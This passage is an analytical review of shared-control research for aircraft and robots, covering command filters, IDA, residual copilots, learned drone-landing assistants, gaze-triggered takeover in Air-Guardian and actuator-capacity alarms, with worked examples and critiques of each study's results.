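A controller can also reject a command without sending one of its own. Broad, Murphey and Argall (2018), in *Learning Models for Shared Control of Human-Machine Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, built a filter of this kind for another version of Lunar Lander. The system learned how the lander responds to its thrusters, and a standard optimisation method then used that model to work out the best command. The model came from ten flights by a person and had the form

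next state = A · (current state) + B · (thruster command).

The state contains the lander's position, its heading and how fast each is changing. A and B are tables of numbers fitted to the recorded flights. Broad and colleagues obtained them using the *Koopman operator*, a mathematical tool for describing complicated motion with linear equations, usually by tracking more quantities than the state contains.

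The filter compares the pilot's command with the best command on each axis. If the two have the same sign, the filter passes the pilot's input unchanged. If they have opposite signs, the lander receives zero on that axis. When the best command is a gentle left turn, the filter passes a hard left turn but blocks even a slight right turn. Broad and colleagues acknowledge that an input in the correct direction can still be far too large or too small.

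Sixteen people each flew ten times alone and ten times with each of three filters, which were based on different sources of data. Success didn't improve significantly with the filter (p = 0.28). Broad and colleagues attribute this to the filter's design, which only removes bad inputs and leaves the pilot to supply good ones. Successful flights were significantly faster and more direct with the filter, but that comparison excludes failed flights. Even in failed flights, people kept the lander closer to the target with the filter than without it, which is better evidence that the filter helped.

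Filters based on the pilot's own flights, on those of three other novices, and on an expert's gave similar results. Reddy's copilots sometimes depended on the pilot they trained with, but they had to learn what the pilot's commands meant. Broad's controller already had the target's location, which stayed the same throughout the experiment, so it mainly had to learn how the lander moves.

Broad and colleagues chose to have the filter block a rejected command rather than replace it with the optimal one, because replacement would make it harder for people to understand how they were influencing the lander. Blocking also means the lander never fires an engine that the pilot didn't ask for. But sending no command isn't always safe, because a lander falls when its engines are off, unlike a drone that hovers when it receives no command.

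Broad, Abraham and colleagues (2020), in *Data-driven Koopman Operators for Model-based Shared Control of Human-Machine Systems*, describe the filter as a single test of the whole command:

if u_pilot · u_best ≥ 0, execute u_pilot; otherwise execute 0.

The dot product multiplies the commands axis by axis and adds the results. Suppose the best command is 0.8 on the main engine and 0.5 to the left. If the pilot gives 0.6 on the main engine and 0.5 to the right, the sum is 0.48 − 0.25 = 0.23, so the filter passes the whole command, including the turn in the wrong direction. If the pilot gives only 0.2 on the main engine with the same turn, the sum is 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09, so the filter blocks the useful thrust along with the wrong turn. A filter that checked each axis separately would pass the thrust and block the turn in both cases.

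The 2020 study replaced the linear model with a nonlinear one and tested it on another 16 people. The nonlinear version had a greater effect on people's ability to complete the task, so the earlier disappointing results may have been partly due to the linear model rather than to blocking itself. The filter still doesn't guarantee good performance, as Broad and colleagues point out. If a pilot always pushes the wrong way, the filter blocks every input and the lander receives no command.

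In another test, the model learned during flight, starting from random numbers and updating ten times a second. For the first few moments, the filter accepted or rejected inputs using a meaningless model, which made the lander hard to control. The data suggest that the model becomes useful quickly, but a few moments of arbitrary blocking could be enough to crash a real aircraft near the ground.

### Replacing a command only when it is worse for every goal

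Broad's filter needs to know the goal, and Reddy's copilot has to infer it from the pilot's inputs. A copilot can instead favor outcomes that would help with almost any goal. *AvE* (2020) adds an *empowerment* term to the reward for a copilot like Reddy's. Empowerment measures how many different future situations the pilot can still bring about, so the pilot has more of it when the lander is level than when it is tipping over. Adding this term raised the success rates of simulated pilots in Lunar Lander. According to McMahan, Peng and colleagues in *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), the drawback is that such a copilot keeps the pilot's options open without directly helping with the one the pilot wants.

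Their own method, Interventional Diffusion Assistance (IDA), replaces a command only if it would be a mistake whatever the goal. It begins with an expert controller, trained in simulation with the goal in view. The expert's action-value function can then score any command for any goal. The copilot is a separate network, a diffusion model that turns the pilot's command into one more like the expert's without seeing the goal. At every step, IDA compares the pilot's command with the copilot's for each possible goal and computes

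A = average over goals of sign[Q(copilot's command, goal) − Q(pilot's command, goal)].

The sign is +1 if the copilot's command is better for that goal and −1 if the pilot's is better. The lander executes the copilot's command only if A is exactly 1, meaning the copilot's command is better for every goal. Otherwise, it executes the pilot's command unchanged.

Suppose there are three landing sites. The lander is tipping over and the pilot fires the main engine, which would make things worse. With invented values, this command scores 1, 2 and 2 for the left, centre and right sites, while the copilot's command to level the lander scores 7, 8 and 7. The copilot's command is better for all three sites, so A is 1 and the copilot's command replaces the pilot's. A few seconds later the lander is upright and the pilot thrusts to the right, which scores 3, 5 and 9. The copilot would descend, which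 scores 6, 8 and 6. The copilot's command is better for two sites and worse for the third, so A is one third and the pilot's command stands.

The pilot's command would stand even if the pilot wanted the left-hand site and had pushed the stick the wrong way. IDA can catch tipping over because that is bad for every goal, but it can't catch a competent manoeuvre towards the wrong place. The size of the difference doesn't matter either, so the copilot can replace a command that is a hundredth of a point worse than its own for every site, but not one that is much worse for eight sites and slightly better for the ninth.

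McMahan and colleagues describe the intervention rule as having no settings to tune, unlike Reddy's rule with its α. The designer still has to supply the possible goals, and each added goal can be another reason to leave the pilot's command alone. For goals that could be anywhere, McMahan and colleagues sampled 1,000 positions, which took about 3 milliseconds to check. They also tried IDA without a list of goals, substituting the positions that a simulated robot arm might reach next. A noisy simulated pilot hit 1.6 targets a minute alone, 2.9 with the substitute positions and 3.3 with the real list, so a rough list was still useful in that task.

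### How much does the guarantee cover?

McMahan and colleagues give two lower bounds on IDA's expected total reward, J:

J_IDA ≥ J_pilot − β · K

J_IDA ≥ J_copilot − (1 − β) · K

where K = R · (γ / (1 − γ))² · D.

J_pilot is the expected reward if the pilot flies alone, and J_copilot is the expected reward if the aircraft always executes the copilot's command. β, which ranges from 0 to 1, is a weighted measure of how often IDA intervenes. R is the difference between the largest and smallest possible reward for one step, and γ is the discount on later rewards from the action-value function. D, which ranges from 0 to 2, measures how much the pilot's and copilot's choices differ.

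If the pilot is nearly perfect, the copilot almost never has a better command, so β is close to 0 and the first penalty disappears. IDA then does at least as well as the pilot alone. McMahan and colleagues argue that β is close to 1 for a very poor pilot, so IDA does at least as well as the copilot.

Most pilots are somewhere in between, and for them the bounds guarantee very little. With γ at 0.99, a common choice, the squared term is 9,801. If β is 0.1 and D is 1, the first penalty is about 980R. But the total rewards of the best and worst possible flights can differ by at most R / (1 − γ), or 100R. The bound therefore doesn't rule out IDA turning the best possible flight into the worst.

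The argument for poor pilots also has a gap. The proof assumes that when IDA doesn't intervene, the pilot's command is at least as good as the copilot's for every goal, but the actual rule only requires this for one goal. A pilot who wants the left-hand site but keeps flying to the right could be doing as badly as possible, and IDA still wouldn't intervene because those commands suit the right-hand site.

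Even the part of the guarantee that holds depends on accurate action values. When the expert trained only from the usual starting positions, its values were poor in unfamiliar situations and IDA became less effective, though training from random starting positions helped. The values also assume that the expert will fly from the next step onwards. A steep descent might score well because the expert could recover from it, even if the novice can't.

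### Eight novices with IDA

In Lunar Lander, simulated pilots landed successfully more often when IDA's intervention rule decided when the copilot acted than when the copilot altered every command. A simulated expert succeeded every time, both alone and with IDA, but only 93% of the time with the same copilot always active. A noisy pilot succeeded 21% of the time alone, 75% with the copilot always active and 83% with IDA. With a simpler neural network as the copilot, the noisy pilot succeeded 54% of the time when it was always active and again 83% with the intervention rule, so for this pilot the rule made up for the weaker copilot.

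Eight people with no previous experience then flew 90 times in each of three modes, using a game controller with two joysticks. They didn't know which mode was active.

| Mode | Landed at the goal | Crashed | Ran out of time | Landed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot alone | 14.0% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Copilot always active | 68.2% | 3.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| IDA | 91.7% | 8.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

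Crashes were more than twice as common with IDA as with the copilot always active, as they were when Reddy added a person to a copilot. But with IDA, people who didn't crash almost always reached the goal. With the copilot always active, over a quarter of flights ended with the lander still in the air when time ran out or on the ground in the wrong place. Which mode is better depends on how much worse a crash is than these other failures. In a game it is no worse, but for an aircraft with people on board, the always-active copilot would look better.

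After flying, people rated each mode from 1 to 5 for how easy the task was, how much in control they felt and how much they believed their inputs had affected the lander's path. McMahan and colleagues used the last question to measure autonomy. IDA scored significantly higher than the constant copilot on all three. Its autonomy score was about the same as that for flying alone, even though people nearly always crashed when flying alone and nearly always landed with IDA.

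The timing of the interventions may help explain this. They were most common at the start of a flight, when the game gives the lander a random push, and at touchdown. In between, people mostly flew the lander themselves. But the ratings measure how much influence people believed they had, and these novices had little experience of how the lander should respond. An experienced pilot might notice a replaced command at touchdown that a beginner would attribute to luck.

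## Can a controller correct a pilot's commands without being told the goal?

IDA leaves most of the pilot's commands alone, but a designer has to supply the goals it checks them against. A designer who can't list the goals can usually still say what every flight should avoid, such as hitting the ground hard. That can be enough to train a controller that adds a correction, called a *residual*, to the pilot's command:

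u = u_pilot + u_residual

The controller's residual is added to the pilot's command, as in the Airbus sum, but the controller sees that command before choosing the residual. If the pilot commands a descent of 1 metre per second close to the ground and the residual is 0.6 metres per second upwards, the drone descends at 0.4 metres per second. A residual of zero leaves the pilot in full control, and one equal and opposite to the pilot's command cancels it. The formula doesn't limit the controller's authority, so any restraint has to come from the training or a separate cap.

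### The smallest correction that avoids a crash

Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, train the controller to solve this problem:

minimise the average size of u_residual, subject to J ≥ d

J is the expected total reward for things that matter on any flight, and d is a minimum that the designer chooses. In Lunar Lander, the reward penalises crashing, leaving the screen and using fuel, and encourages slow, upright flight, but it doesn't depend on the flags.

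The floor alone would allow some useless solutions. Schaff and Walter give the example of a car that avoids collisions because its assistant cancels every command and keeps it stationary. Minimising the residual is meant to rule this out, since cancelling every command takes large corrections.

To train a network, they combine the two requirements into one quantity:

average size of u_residual + λ · (d − J)

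The multiplier λ, which is never negative, sets how heavily falling below the floor is penalized. Training adjusts the network to make the whole quantity smaller, while λ rises when J is below d and falls when J is above it. In practice, the size of the residual gets a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the reward gets λ/(1 + λ), so the two count equally when λ is 1, and the reward has 90% of the weight when λ is 9. The designer therefore has to choose d, but doesn't have to decide in advance how to weigh intervention against crashes.

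The floor applies only to the average score across flights. Suppose a safe flight scores 100, a crash scores −300 and the floor is 50. A controller that crashed 12 of every 100 flights would average 52 and still pass. The average is also taken over the pilots used in training, so the floor is not guaranteed to hold for a pilot who flies differently. Safety filters that make the smallest change needed to keep each command safe are designed to give a stricter guarantee.

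### Staying in the air without reaching the target

Schaff and Walter trained their copilot for 100 million steps, far more than a person could fly. They therefore recorded nine novices playing Lunar Lander and 14 flying a simulated quadrotor, and trained a separate network to imitate each one. The copilot then trained with these imitators, switching between them at random. The imitators flew very badly, landing between the flags in 0.3% of attempts without help.

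For comparison, the researchers also trained copilots with laggy and noisy pilots similar to Reddy's. The laggy pilot repeated its last action 80% of the time, and the noisy one acted at random half the time.

The quadrotor had to reach a floating target despite small random pushes that imitated gusts. It had six degrees of freedom (three directions of movement and three axes of rotation). The pilot controlled the total thrust and the turning force about each axis, so it had to balance the aircraft as well as steer it. The table shows how often each simulated pilot reached the target, followed by how often it crashed.

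| Copilot trained with | Laggy pilot | Noisy pilot | Imitation pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copilot | 67.6% / 23.4% | 77.2% / 21.2% | 1.8% / 90.0% |
| Laggy pilot | 6.0% / 0.8% | 0.8% / 7.5% | 0.5% / 18.3% |
| Noisy pilot | 70.0% / 20.2% | 91.7% / 0.2% | 0.4% / 75.8% |
| Imitation pilots | 68.6% / 20.0% | 86.8% / 0.2% | 0.3% / 0.1% |

The copilot trained with the laggy pilot nearly eliminated that pilot's crashes but also stopped the pilot from reaching the target. Schaff and Walter attribute this to a strong stabilising force. The result is close to the stationary car that their objective was supposed to prevent, so penalising large corrections didn't reliably preserve the pilot's ability to reach its goal.

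The copilot trained with imitators kept the imitation pilot in the air almost every time, though the pilot still hardly ever reached the target. This is a reasonable result for a controller trained only to avoid certain outcomes. The simulator's task description included the target's position, but the copilot was not rewarded for reaching it.

In Lunar Lander, the copilot trained with the noisy pilot looked best by success rate. It raised the laggy pilot's rate from 39% to 83% and the noisy pilot's from 20% to 87%, but the imitation pilot still crashed in 48% of flights. The imitation pilot crashed in only 1.5% of flights with the copilot trained on imitators, which Schaff and Walter chose for their tests with people.

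Sixteen men played Lunar Lander with Schaff and Walter's copilot and with a placebo that never changed their commands, without knowing which was which. They landed successfully 90% of the time on average with the real copilot, and each did significantly better than with the placebo. Reddy's players had succeeded between 30% and 80% of the time, but Schaff and Walter warn against a strict comparison, partly because Reddy had made the game easier by strengthening the lander.

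In a separate task, the same 16 people had to fly to a random point on the screen, sometimes in a top corner, where the copilot hadn't been during training. The copilot again significantly improved every participant's success rate, with no retraining. This is better evidence than the landing result that the copilot can help without being told the goal, because a copilot that had only learned to land would have hindered the participants.

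The quadrotor was harder. Of 16 other people who flew it in simulation, seven had significantly higher success rates with the copilot and 11 had significantly lower crash rates. The copilot often overrode the pilot's commands in order to steady the drone, and more flights ran out of time. Even so, the participants rated the copilot more helpful and trustworthy than the placebo.

### Adding noise to a command and then removing it

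A controller can also learn from recordings of experts what good commands look like, then move the pilot's command towards them. In 2023, Yoneda and colleagues proposed doing this with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. Training adds random noise to an expert's command and adjusts the network to remove the noise. The trained network can start from pure noise and produce a command that an expert might have given in the same situation.

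Yoneda and colleagues start from the pilot's command instead. The program adds some noise to it, and the network removes the noise as if it were cleaning up an expert's command. In simplified form, the first step is

noisy command = √(1 − n) · u_pilot + √n · ε,

where ε is random and n is the amount of noise, from 0 to 1. With n at 0, the pilot's command goes through unchanged. With n at 1, nothing of it survives, and the network produces an expert's command that might suit a different goal.

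Suppose the recorded experts passed the tree 20° to the left or 20° to the right equally often, and the pilot steers 5° left, into the trunk. Suppose also that removing the noise moves each heading to the nearer route. If the noise typically shifts the heading by 2°, the drone takes the left-hand route more than 99% of the time. If it typically shifts it by 10°, the drone goes right almost a third of the time, even though the pilot steered left. With too little noise, however, the network can make only a small change and may leave the drone heading for the trunk. Unlike blending, the method is not trained to produce headings between the two routes, because no expert flew there.

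McMahan and colleagues' always-active copilot, which helped novices land but made a simulated expert slightly worse, was of this kind.

The method needs recordings of people or programs that already do the task well. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, tested a related technique that steers the network towards the pilot's command while the network removes the noise. They tested it on simulated robot-arm tasks and scored progress from 0 to 1. On threading a nut, a network trained on 2,000 successful expert runs scored 0.61 by itself but no more than 0.34 when steered by any of five simulated pilots. A network trained on less than five minutes of ordinary human control scored 0.01 at best. Steering an expert network towards a pilot's commands can therefore make it perform much worse, although the study did not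 test Yoneda's own method.

### Landing on the platform the pilot means

Someone flying a drone from a distance can easily see whether it is too far left or too high, but has trouble judging how far away it is. So the pilot knows which platform to land on but can't tell when the drone is above it. A camera under the drone shows the platforms, but not which one the pilot has chosen.

Backman, Kulić and Chung (2020), in *Learning to Assist Drone Landings*, built a copilot to compensate for what the pilot can't see. If the copilot's command exceeds a small threshold, the drone flies at the average of the pilot's and copilot's commanded velocities. Otherwise it follows the pilot alone. The controller share w is therefore always 0.5 or 0.

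This is blending, but an equal blend is also a residual:

(u_pilot + u_controller) / 2 = u_pilot + (u_controller − u_pilot) / 2

The copilot trains with the averaging in place and receives the pilot's command as an input, so it can allow for both. If the pilot commands 1 metre per second forward and the drone should stop, the copilot can learn to command 1 metre per second backward. Training this way also weakens the objection that blending might fly the drone into the tree. Trautman's argument concerns two plans made separately and then averaged, whereas this copilot would be penalised in training for a crash that the average caused and could learn to choose a different command.

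To choose from a continuous range of velocities, Backman and colleagues use a reinforcement-learning algorithm called TD3. One network, the *actor*, chooses a velocity. Two others, the *critics*, each estimate the action value of that choice. The critics learn from a target that uses the lower of their two estimates for the next step:

target = r + γ · min(Q₁, Q₂)

If the critics estimate the next step's value at 8 and 5, the algorithm uses 5. An actor trained to maximise a critic's score tends to learn commands that the critic overrates, and using the lower estimate reduces the effect of these errors.

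Thirty-three people tested the copilot in a web browser, using a keyboard to land a simulated drone on one of five platforms. About three-quarters had no more than five hours' experience with real drones. Each person made 16 landings alone and 16 with the copilot.

| | Alone | With copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the right platform | 26.4% | 74.9% |
| Landed on the nearest platform, right or wrong | 29.5% | 93.8% |
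| Crashed | 70.5% | 6.2% |
| Median distance from the right platform's centre | 1.06 m | 0.29 m |
| Mean distance from the right platform's centre | 1.35 m | 1.02 m |

Almost a fifth of the assisted flights ended safely on the wrong platform. The platforms were about 4 metres apart, so these landings kept the mean error high even though the typical landing was much more accurate. Novices often aimed for the gap between two platforms because they misjudged the distance, so the copilot had to infer which one they meant. It inferred the right platform 79% of the time.

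In the last three seconds before the copilot landed on a wrong platform, 68% of the pilots were trying to descend and another 21% were doing little or nothing. A pilot who descends without realising the drone is over the wrong platform gives the copilot the same input as one who agrees with its choice. Backman and colleagues argue that pilots would prefer a safe landing in the wrong place to a crash. That seems right unless someone is standing on the platform.

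In tests with simulated pilots, the average landing error was 0.67 metres without help, 0.25 metres with the copilot and 0.10 metres with a version of the copilot that was given the goal. The copilot therefore provided most of the benefit without the goal, but adding the goal more than halved the remaining error.

### Teaching a copilot to read the stick

The team's next copilot flew a real drone with two downward-facing colour and depth cameras, one at the front and one at the back. One network compressed their images into a short list of numbers describing the surroundings. The actor received this list, the drone's position and velocity, and the pilot's current command. It also had a memory of earlier moments, because it is hard to infer where the pilot is going from a single push on the stick.

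During training, the critics received the position of the platform that the simulated pilot was aiming for, but the actor didn't. The critics could therefore penalise a perfect landing on the wrong platform, and the actor had to learn to avoid such landings using only the pilot's inputs and the surroundings. The drone doesn't need the critics after training. When the team withheld the goal from the critics too, the copilot made correct, safe landings in 55% of flights by the end of training. Versions whose critics had the goal reached that level in the first 22% of training.

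The trained copilot's guess about the pilot's goal shows only in its corrections, whereas Dragan and Srinivasa's method calculates a probability for each possible goal. In flights with human pilots, the copilot changed their commands little when the drone was more than 1.5 metres from the platform, more as the drone approached, and less again within the last 0.3 metres, when it was usually lined up. The copilot's reward included a penalty for differing from the pilot, which discouraged corrections based on weak evidence.

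The copilot had no information about how many platforms there were or where they stood, but every good landing in its training was on a platform. If a pilot wanted to land on the floor between two platforms, that landing would have counted as a failure in training.

The simulated pilots in that world had four characteristics, which the program drew at random:

- Conformity is how readily the pilot goes along with the copilot's direction.
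- Skill is how quickly the pilot's estimate of the platform's position improves.
- Thumb speed is how abruptly the pilot moves the joystick.
- Boldness is how far the pilot pushes it, and therefore how fast the drone flies.

Each simulated pilot starts with a mistaken idea of where the platform is and updates it at every step:

new estimate = old estimate + conformity · (u_controller − u_pilot) / K₁ + skill · (true position − old estimate) / K₂

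K₁ and K₂ are constants that set the size of the updates. If K₂ is 10 and the copilot agrees with the pilot, a pilot with a skill of 0.5 removes 5% of the remaining error at each step. At five steps a second, the error halves in just under 3 seconds. With a skill of 0.1, halving the error takes about 14 seconds, and by then the pilot may already have landed in the wrong place. The program also makes less compliant pilots push back against the copilot when it persistently disagrees with them.

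### Twenty-eight people and a real drone

The researchers trained the copilot entirely in simulation, then directly tested it with 28 people. The participants stood 11 metres from the middle of a three-by-three grid of platforms, each half a metre square. The researchers switched off the ceiling lights and lit the area from its edges so that nobody could judge the drone's position from its shadow. Each person made ten landings alone and ten with the copilot.

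*From Novice to Skilled* (Backman, Kulić and Chung, 2023) reports that the copilot raised the landing success rate from 51.4% to 98.2%. The average landing error fell from 33 to 9 centimetres, and assisted landings took about a third less time. The best unassisted pilot succeeded 80% of the time, while the lowest success rate with the copilot was 90%. Pilots with more experience did better than less experienced ones when flying alone, but not when assisted. However, about half of the pilots had never flown a drone, and only around a tenth had more than 50 hours of practice.

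This is much stronger evidence than Reddy's test with four drone pilots, because the copilot had to work out the goal and each person flew a real aircraft. The conditions were still favourable, because the drone flew indoors, motion-capture cameras measured its position, and a computer on the ground ran the copilot.

People disagreed about how noticeable the help should be. In written comments, 29% liked the copilot's subtlety most, and some hadn't noticed it at all. But 21% complained that they couldn't tell what it was doing. Another 18% disliked that it landed automatically when near a platform, and some of them wanted to control the height themselves while it handled the horizontal position.

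To address the complaint about communication, the team put red and green lights on the drone in its next system. The copilot learned when to use them by training with simulated pilots that reacted in set ways. After seeing green for long enough, a simulated pilot would descend or take a photograph. After seeing red, it would push the stick no more than half as hard, which gave the copilot more control. Some ignored the lights, and others became frustrated if a light stayed on too long.

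In this study, 29 people had to photograph some platforms and land on others, with the drone facing the right way each time. With the copilot, the success rate rose from 16.7% to 95.6% for landing and from 54.3% to 96.2% for photographs. The lights cut the time needed for photographs by about 20%, and people preferred them for that task. The copilot had to infer both the pilot's task and the intended platform, which Backman and colleagues found ordinary TD3 struggled to learn. They added a second training exercise in which the network had to recall facts such as how long ago the pilot had asked for a photograph. In simulated tests, the exercise and a memory shared by the actor and critics together raised success from 76% to 98% for landing and from 46% to 95% for photographs.

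### Building a pilot to train with

All these copilots learned from simulated pilots, so they may have adapted to habits that real people don't share. Reddy's copilots sometimes helped little when paired with an unfamiliar simulated pilot, and Schaff and Walter's quadrotor results show that a copilot trained with the wrong partner can make a capable pilot perform much worse.

Backman's team tried to avoid this by training their copilot on simulated pilots that varied in four characteristics. They used 1,000 simulated landings to compare it with a copilot trained on pilots that had only two of these, conformity and skill. Their copilot succeeded in 96.4% of landings and the other in 81.6%, mostly failing by landing slightly off the platform. The test favoured their copilot because the simulated pilots in the test also had all four characteristics. The copilot's later success with people is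 better evidence that the pilot model was realistic enough for landing.

Writing such a model requires knowing how people fly. Training a network to imitate recordings avoids that, but the network is least reliable in situations missing from the recordings, and a copilot creates those situations whenever it moves the aircraft somewhere the pilot wouldn't have gone alone. Sha and colleagues deal with this by replaying recorded commands instead of training a network to play the pilot. Their simulated pilot searches less than five minutes of recordings for the commands closest to the current one. It picks one of them at random, favouring the closest, and replays the next few commands from that recording. The program sometimes adds bursts of noise for variety. Apart from this noise, every command is one that a person gave, including some from failed attempts.

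The table shows progress on threading a nut in simulation, where 1 means finished.

| Copilot trained with | Laggy pilot | Noisy pilot | Expert pilot | Imitation pilot | Replay pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copilot | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Imitation pilot | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Replay pilot | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.81 |

The copilot trained with the imitation pilot badly hurt every pilot's performance, including the expert's. Sha and colleagues think that it rarely saw a successful attempt during training and so learned to collect the smaller rewards for moving neatly. The copilot trained with replayed commands did best with its own training partner, but it also helped all four unfamiliar pilots. When the expert inserted a peg, though, progress fell from 0.99 alone to 0.93 with this copilot.

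Sixteen people then used a real robot arm. Twelve novices meshed gears and inserted pegs, and four experienced operators threaded nuts. Success rates were higher with the copilot than without it on all three tasks, by up to 30% for the nuts. Novices meshing gears also did better with this copilot than with the one trained on an imitation network.

These copilots got more information about the goal than Schaff and Walter's did, since each trained on one task and received a reward for finishing it. The results also come from a tabletop robot arm, which can stay still while its operator thinks. A drone in a gust keeps moving and may soon be in a situation that five minutes of recordings don't cover.

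Sha and colleagues also acknowledge that their simulated pilot assumes people behave the same way with a copilot as without one. But as the 28 people who flew Backman's real drone came to trust the copilot, they flew faster, descended more aggressively and took less care in lining up with the platform. Some described themselves as "reckless". Their average error with the copilot grew from 8 centimetres in the early landings to 11 in the last four, which also accounted for four of the five failures. They improved with practice when they flew without the copilot.

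## How can the system tell that the pilot needs help?

When Backman's copilot landed the simulated drone on the wrong platform, the pilot's inputs often gave no sign of the mistake. An eye tracker might have shown that the pilot was looking at a different platform. A system can also monitor how close the aircraft's control surfaces are to their limits. This can show that whoever is flying has little control authority left, though it doesn't measure the pilot. Researchers have tested both signals as triggers for transferring control between a person and a machine.

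### Comparing the pilot's gaze with a network's inputs

Air-Guardian, a system from MIT, tracks the pilot's eyes and gives control to a learned controller when the pilot seems to be looking in the wrong place. In *Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention*, Yin, Chahine and colleagues (2022) use the controller's own network to define the wrong place. They trained this network, the guardian, to turn images of the scene into flight commands, using imitation learning on two hours of expert flights through a simulated canyon.

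An algorithm called VisualBackProp then produces a *saliency map*, which scores each pixel for its influence on the guardian's command:

score of a pixel = c · (value of the pixel) · (sum over paths of the product of activations along each path)

A path is a route through the network from the pixel to the output, an activation is the strength of the signal at a step of that route, and c is a constant. One weak activation brings the product close to zero, so a pixel scores highly only if strong signals run from it all the way to the output.

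The program reduces this map to a single point, the average position of the pixels weighted by their scores:

centre = Σ mᵢxᵢ / Σ mᵢ

Here xᵢ is the position of pixel i and mᵢ is its score. Suppose a waypoint 60 pixels right of the middle of the image has three-quarters of the total score, and a canyon wall 20 pixels left of the middle has the rest. The centre is then 0.75 × 60 − 0.25 × 20, or 40 pixels right of the middle. A pilot who looks at the waypoint is looking 20 pixels from the centre, and one who looks at the wall is looking 60 pixels from it. With a threshold of 50 pixels, the guardian would take over only from the pilot looking at the wall.

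In the September 2023 version of the paper, the inequality in the equation for this switch is reversed. The equation gives the guardian control when the distance is at or below the threshold, but according to the text, the guardian takes over when the distance is above it. A system that used this equation would take over from attentive pilots but not from distracted ones.

The switch feeds into an optimisation that chooses the final command, u, over the next few steps. In simplified form, it minimises

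Q_pilot · (distance from u to u_pilot) + I · Q_guardian · (distance from u to u_guardian),

subject to the aircraft staying within a set of safe conditions. I is 1 when the guardian intervenes and 0 otherwise, and the two Qs are weights that the designer chooses. When I is 0, the second term disappears and the aircraft follows the pilot, provided the command is safe. When I is 1, the command has to stay close to both. If the distances are squared, as is usual in this kind of optimisation, the answer for a single command is a blend with

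w = Q_guardian / (Q_pilot + Q_guardian).

In the simulator trials, though, control switched completely to the guardian, so Air-Guardian worked by gating.

Reducing a map to its centre can mislead the system, just as blending flew the drone into the tree. Suppose the guardian's map highlights the gaps on both sides of the trunk equally. The centre is then on the trunk, so a pilot staring at the trunk matches it perfectly, while a pilot looking at either gap might lose control to the guardian. Yin and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing a type of network whose map concentrated on the waypoint. When they trained a more common type, an LSTM, on the same data, its map highlighted the waypoint much less clearly, so the test depends on the choice of network as well as on where the pilot looks.

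A pilot can also look in the right place and still fly badly. Yin and colleagues concede that their system can't fully guarantee safety, because it doesn't check the pilot's command while the pilot's attention matches the guardian's. The safe set in the optimisation could provide that check, but another network would first have to estimate its limits from the camera image. They leave this for future work.

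Their appendix argues that a pilot whose attention map is close enough to the guardian's can fly as safely as the guardian. The proof treats each map as the rate at which the command changes with the image. But under that definition, two pilots can have identical maps even if one always steers 20° further left than the other. The proof also assumes that the guardian keeps the aircraft safe whenever it flies alone.

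### Half as many collisions

Yin and colleagues tested the system with six people who had no training in the task. They chose untrained people over professional pilots because the guardian, after limited training, flew no better than a professional. Each person flew a simulated fixed-wing aircraft through the canyon ten times alone and ten times with the guardian, while an eye tracker measured their gaze.

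The collision rate fell from 46% to 23% (p = 0.0004), and the average reward rose from 0.31 to 0.49. Each waypoint was worth 0.5, so people collected fewer than one per flight on average even with help. The task was hard for the person and the guardian together, and the results don't show whether the system would help someone who could already do it well.

Six people also flew a real quadrotor towards a red camping chair. The guardian for this test had learned from about 100 expert flights in woodland, recorded in different seasons. Each person made eight flights alone and eight with the guardian, from four starting points.

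| Average over flights | Pilot alone | With guardian | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | 1.56 | 1.10 | 0.0000016 |
| Largest deviation from a straight path | 1.03 | 0.86 | 0.05 |

Yin and colleagues interpret the lower speed and straighter path as signs of a smaller risk of hitting something. The evidence for the straighter path is borderline. The evidence for the lower speed is clear, but the guardian might only have learned to fly slowly, and a simple speed limit would have had the same effect.

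It's also unclear whether the quadrotor results depended on gaze. Yin and colleagues sometimes used measured gaze as a proxy for the pilot's attention, and sometimes used the saliency map of a network trained to imitate one pilot. They don't make clear which produced the figures in the table. If it was the imitation network, the system was comparing two networks' responses to an image and would not have detected a real pilot looking away.

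Neither study reports flights by the guardian alone, so the results can't separate the effect of the gaze test from the effect of the guardian's flying. If the guardian flew the canyon better than these six novices, giving it control at random moments would also have reduced collisions. A stronger experiment would include solo flights by the guardian and flights in which it took over at random for the same total time.

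MIT News' *AI copilot enhances human precision for safer aviation* repeats the researchers' argument that monitoring a pilot's attention can reveal a risk earlier than waiting for the aircraft to leave a safe region. This is plausible because a pilot usually looks away before the aircraft drifts. But the reported measurements cover collisions, rewards, speed and path, not how much warning the gaze test gave.

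### How far the controls can still move

The other signal comes from the aircraft. An actuator is the device that moves a control surface, and it can only move it so far. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, call the remaining range the *capacity for manoeuvre*. At any moment, the capacity of one actuator is

c = 1 − |u| / u_max,

where u is its current command and u_max is its limit. An elevator at 60% of its maximum deflection has a capacity of 0.4, and one at its limit has none. For an aircraft with several actuators, the calculation uses the smallest capacity among them. To score a whole flight, Eraslan and colleagues take a kind of average of this value (the root mean square) from the moment something goes wrong, then divide it by the reserve they want to keep.

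They tested two ways of using this measure. In both, the person helps the autopilot, the reverse of Air-Guardian. Neither autopilot is a learned controller. One has fixed settings, and the other is *adaptive*, meaning it adjusts its settings in flight according to equations its designers wrote. The measure would also work with a trained neural policy, because it is calculated only from the actuators' limits and the commands sent to them.

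In the first arrangement, the fixed autopilot flies until a failure changes how the aircraft responds, and then the pilot takes over. The trigger compares how fast the capacity is changing with how fast it normally changes:

F = (rate of change − normal average) / (3 × normal standard deviation)

The alarm goes off when F, after some smoothing, reaches 1 or −1. In the harsher of two tests, the rate averaged 0.028 with a standard deviation of 0.038, so a sustained rate above 0.142 or below −0.086 would set off the alarm.

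Fifteen people, one of them a pilot, took this test on a desktop simulator. They had to keep a ball, representing the aircraft's nose, inside a circle that moved up and down. After 50 seconds, the aircraft became more sluggish and began responding with a delay of 0.2 seconds. A sound signaled each person to take over. It played immediately, after 1.1 seconds (when the capacity trigger would go off), or after 5.5 seconds. People reacted in about a second in every case.

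| Who flew after the failure | Tracking error | Capacity score |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot throughout | 478 | 8.92 |
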